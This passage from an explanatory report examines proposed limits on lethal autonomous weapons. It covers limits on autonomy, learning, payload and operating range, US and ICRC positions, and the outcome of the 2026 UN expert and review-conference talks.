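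Testers could save effort by calculating the payload's effect instead of measuring it, since a dummy warhead of the same weight would leave the software's choices unchanged. That would cut the combinations to eight and the trials to 2,400. They could run many of the trials on recorded sensor data, but would need live exercises to test supervisors' reactions and failures in flight. The results would hold only for places like those in the trials, and a busy road or a sudden loss of satellite navigation could change them.

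## Limits set on each driver

Governments can limit a driver without knowing exactly how much it adds to the total risk. Many of the proposed limits appear in a December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS, the UN's group of experts on autonomous weapons. States have already put a few others into law or national policy. In the table, p is the probability of a wrong engagement, t is the time until someone stops a failing weapon, M is the number of munitions the weapon carries, and h is the harm from each wrong attack.

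| Driver | Limit | Status | What it reduces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves each attack | Some weapons work this way; the 2025 draft did not require it | p, and further attacks after an error | The person believes a wrong label or has no time to check it |
| Autonomy | A person can interrupt or deactivate the weapon | 2025 draft | t | The weapon attacks too fast, or jamming blocks the command |
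| Learning | The model stays fixed in service, and testers re-examine it after a change | US policy requires retesting; the 2025 draft restricted changes during a mission | Uncertainty about p | Conditions change and the fixed model gets worse |
| Payload | Fewer or smaller munitions | Law for parties to the cluster munitions convention | M and h | The army makes more attacks |
| Payload | A maximum number of attacks | 2025 draft, without a figure | Attacks per failure | The army launches more weapons |
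| Range and duration | Limits on time and area | US policy and the 2025 draft, without figures | False targets met, and the age of the operator's information | Civilians enter the area, or spoofing hides that the weapon has left it |
| Range and duration | Self-destruction or self-deactivation | 2025 draft | t | The mechanism fails, or works over a town |

A maximum number of attacks has an advantage over the other limits because neither jamming nor spoofing defeats it. A weapon can count its own shots without a radio link or a known position. In the previous section's example, a drone with 40 missiles lost contact for half an hour, made 30 attacks and harmed about 9.4 people. If it had been required to stop after four attacks until a person renewed its permission, it would have harmed about 1.3. However, the limit would not prevent the first four attacks, and it would make no difference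 to a weapon with one warhead.

A limit on each weapon can also backfire, because dividing a search among several munitions can raise the expected number of wrong attacks. Suppose an army wants to search 200 square kilometres that turn out to contain no valid targets, with the same false targets and error rates as in the earlier search example. One munition searching the whole area makes 0.63 wrong attacks on average. If a rule lets each munition search only 20 square kilometres, the army may send ten, which together make 0.95 on average. To reduce the risk, the rule has to limit the whole operation. The 2025 draft referred to "the scale of the operation", which could cover all ten munitions.

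Other parts of the draft were looser. For example, states were to ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon could destroy or disable itself. A drone with a radio stop command but no shutdown timer would satisfy this, even though jamming could prevent anyone from stopping it.

The draft also required that a weapon not significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. If those parameters were "tanks, in this valley, for 30 minutes", a self-updating classifier could leave all three unchanged while learning to label lorries as tanks. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes a later draft under which only a person could also change the weapon's target parameters. That wording would rule this out if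 "target parameters" included what the classifier has learned to label as a tank, and not just the word "tank".

### Controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its users

The 2020 study by Boulanin and colleagues organises such limits into a general scheme that combines three types of control to reduce or compensate for the user's uncertainty about what the weapon will attack.

Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict its task, the types of target it can engage, where and for how long it operates, and the effects it can have. They also include deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms. Controls on the environment exclude civilians during the operation or limit the weapon's use to places where there are none. Controls through human–machine interaction let the user supervise the weapon and intervene.

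In the climate framework's terms, the first type of control mainly reduces the hazard and the second reduces exposure. Supervision shortens t. Combining the controls is safer than relying on any one of them, because different events defeat each. In the 1988 exercise off Hawaii, the US Navy relied on keeping ships away from the target area, and when that failed, no other safeguard prevented its missile from hitting a freighter. But heavy electronic warfare can defeat two types of control at once by blocking the stop command and giving the weapon a false position.

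Boulanin and colleagues say the law requires the user to have "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects in an attack and to be able to limit them, but they do not specify an acceptable failure rate. One commander might accept a 5% chance of a wrong engagement and another only 0.1%. By a rule of thumb for testing, showing that a weapon meets the first standard takes about 60 realistic trials without a failure, and showing that it meets the second takes about 3,000.

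The scheme's main strength is that it does not depend on a particular technology, so it covers an old mine as well as a drone with a neural network. Its drawback is that it has no separate category for learning. A time limit reduces the harm a bad update can do, but the user still needs to know whether the weapon is running the model that testers examined.

### American policy, the Red Cross and China

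The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers several of the same drivers. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from its operator. A weapon whose communications are jammed cannot get that input, so it would have to break off. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, testers must evaluate the weapon again.

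The directive sets no maximum time, area or number of attacks, and leaves those decisions to commanders and officials. This lets them set a stricter limit for a town than for open sea. But an outsider cannot tell from the directive whether a particular limit is strict enough. The directive binds only the US military, and the department can revise it without any other country's consent.

In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons to target only "military objectives by nature". The ICRC also wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, Anews reports.

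An object is a military objective by nature if it is inherently military, like a tank or an air-defence radar. A bridge or a civilian lorry becomes a lawful target only because of its location, use or intended use. These can change within minutes, and a weapon's sensors may not be able to detect them. Limiting targets to military objectives by nature would therefore remove many cases in which a weapon recognises an object correctly but should not attack it. The propane tanks that were the likely target in Zaporizhzhia would have been prohibited, and the ban on targeting people would have ruled out the reported test near Bakhmut.

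These rules would not stop a weapon from mistaking a bus for a tank, or from hitting people beside a real tank. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is aimed more directly at such mistakes, but states would have to set a threshold for unpredictability, because without one an army could call almost any weapon predictable enough.

China's position is harder to classify. In September 2026 its delegation supported continuing to develop rules within the convention under which the experts meet, and asked for a mandate acceptable to all. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* argues that China remains rhetorically committed to human control but leaves ample room for interpretation. Such a vague commitment does not establish which weapons China would give up.

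### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts adopted their final text by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Their task was to write elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding.

Delegates first had to describe the weapons the limits would cover. In a United Nations transcript from the last day of the talks, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explains that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a drone that normally waits for approval but selects its own targets when jammed would count as an autonomous weapon.

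The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of objects, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which ones to attack, the description still covers the weapon. Sensor-guided submunitions released over a column of vehicles that a commander has chosen might therefore fall outside the description, even though each submunition picks its own vehicle.

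The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, records what delegations thought they had gained and lost. The text addresses autonomy, at least in general terms, by requiring control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. It also includes measures against bias and measures on accountability.

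Adaptive learning is covered much less well. Norway said the final agreed text left out a requirement for a person to authorise material changes to mission and target parameters. France and Ireland said the text also lacked legal reviews of modified systems. The United States agreed that this subject needed more work, and said the group had run out of time to reach consensus on when and how to review modifications. These statements suggest that the text has no specific limit on weapons that learn in service.

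It is unclear from the public statements whether the final text kept the limits on time, area and number of attacks. Human Rights Watch reported that they were in the draft at the start of the final week. The ICRC later complained that the final text restated general principles and rules but did not give the specific operational guidance that developers and users need, so any limits that remain are probably general. States had accepted such limits before. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the group concluded that year that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations.

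Several states regretted that the text no longer referred to predictability and reliability. Brazil objected that it also no longer recognised a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit, a ban Brazil considers part of existing law. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others weakened widely supported provisions.

Some cuts were made because of wording. The chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons the day before the text was adopted. He explains in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations states already had.

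### The review conference of November 2026

The text then went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a new mandate for the experts. They will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and are to recommend its legal form in 2028, Anews reports. It could become a binding protocol to the convention, but this is not guaranteed. According to Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop".

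Most of the convention's parties had wanted more. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, though not all of them necessarily wanted it to be binding. During the conference, the number of countries supporting a treaty passed 95, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

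The United States and Russia both opposed starting treaty negotiations. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian, says diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but described the American delegates as looking for a compromise. In September the Americans had proposed a mandate of several years, with more sessions, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. The summary lists China among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol, and Britain, France, Germany and Japan among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

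Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. India warned against impeding legitimate research and stigmatising new technology. Singapore hopes for binding rules eventually, but said a premature treaty would have little effect if the states most able to build the weapons did not join.

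Experience gives some support to Singapore's warning. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the cluster munitions convention, and most of the cluster munition casualties recorded in 2025 were in Ukraine. The two-year mandate keeps the main military powers in the talks, but it also lets any one of them block a binding result.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Supporters and opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons agree that the laws of war apply to these weapons. Opponents argue that those laws already prohibit indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so a weapon too unreliable to comply is already unlawful. They add that a new ban might also exclude weapons that would spare civilians. Supporters reply, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, that existing law places duties on states and people but not on machines, which may leave nobody accountable for a machine's mistake.

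Those who argue that existing law suffices are right that it covers autonomous weapons. But the law mostly prescribes results, such as no excessive civilian harm, and leaves commanders to decide whether a weapon may search for ten minutes or ten hours. States also have different obligations, so the claim that existing law suffices may mean something different for each of them. Türkiye told the experts that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains the duty to review new weapons, and that it did not accept the agreed text as a statement of customary law. The United States is not a party to the protocol either.

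Evidence could settle part of the dispute. Trials comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers and remotely piloted drones could test Russia's claim that autonomous weapons reduce harm. Researchers could also measure how many wrong attacks a 30-minute limit prevents and how many valid targets it causes a weapon to miss. They could check whether national rules already impose adequate limits, but only if governments disclosed their settings and accident records.

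Even if every government accepted the same measurements, they would still disagree over how much civilian lives should count against military losses. Suppose a weapon's software gives a 90% probability that an object is a valid target, and everyone agrees that this figure is accurate. By the earlier formula for an attack threshold, a government that considers a wrong attack four times as bad as a missed target would attack, because the probability is above its 80% threshold. A government that considers a wrong attack 19 times as bad would hold fire, because it would require more than 95%.

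The proposed ban on targeting people raises the factual question of how often software would attack someone who was wounded or surrendering. It also raises the moral question of whether a machine may select a person to kill, which would remain even if the software never made such a mistake.

The value of a binding treaty depends partly on whether anyone could check compliance. Inspectors can count the submunitions in a shell, but a time limit or a ban on learning is harder to check because it exists in software, which a unit might be able to change in minutes. Investigators could read the code in the Zaporizhzhia drone because its makers had left it unencrypted. If the code were encrypted, they would need to be given access to the weapon's software and mission records. Türkiye has stated for the record that nothing in the experts' text should require states to share source code or training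 data.
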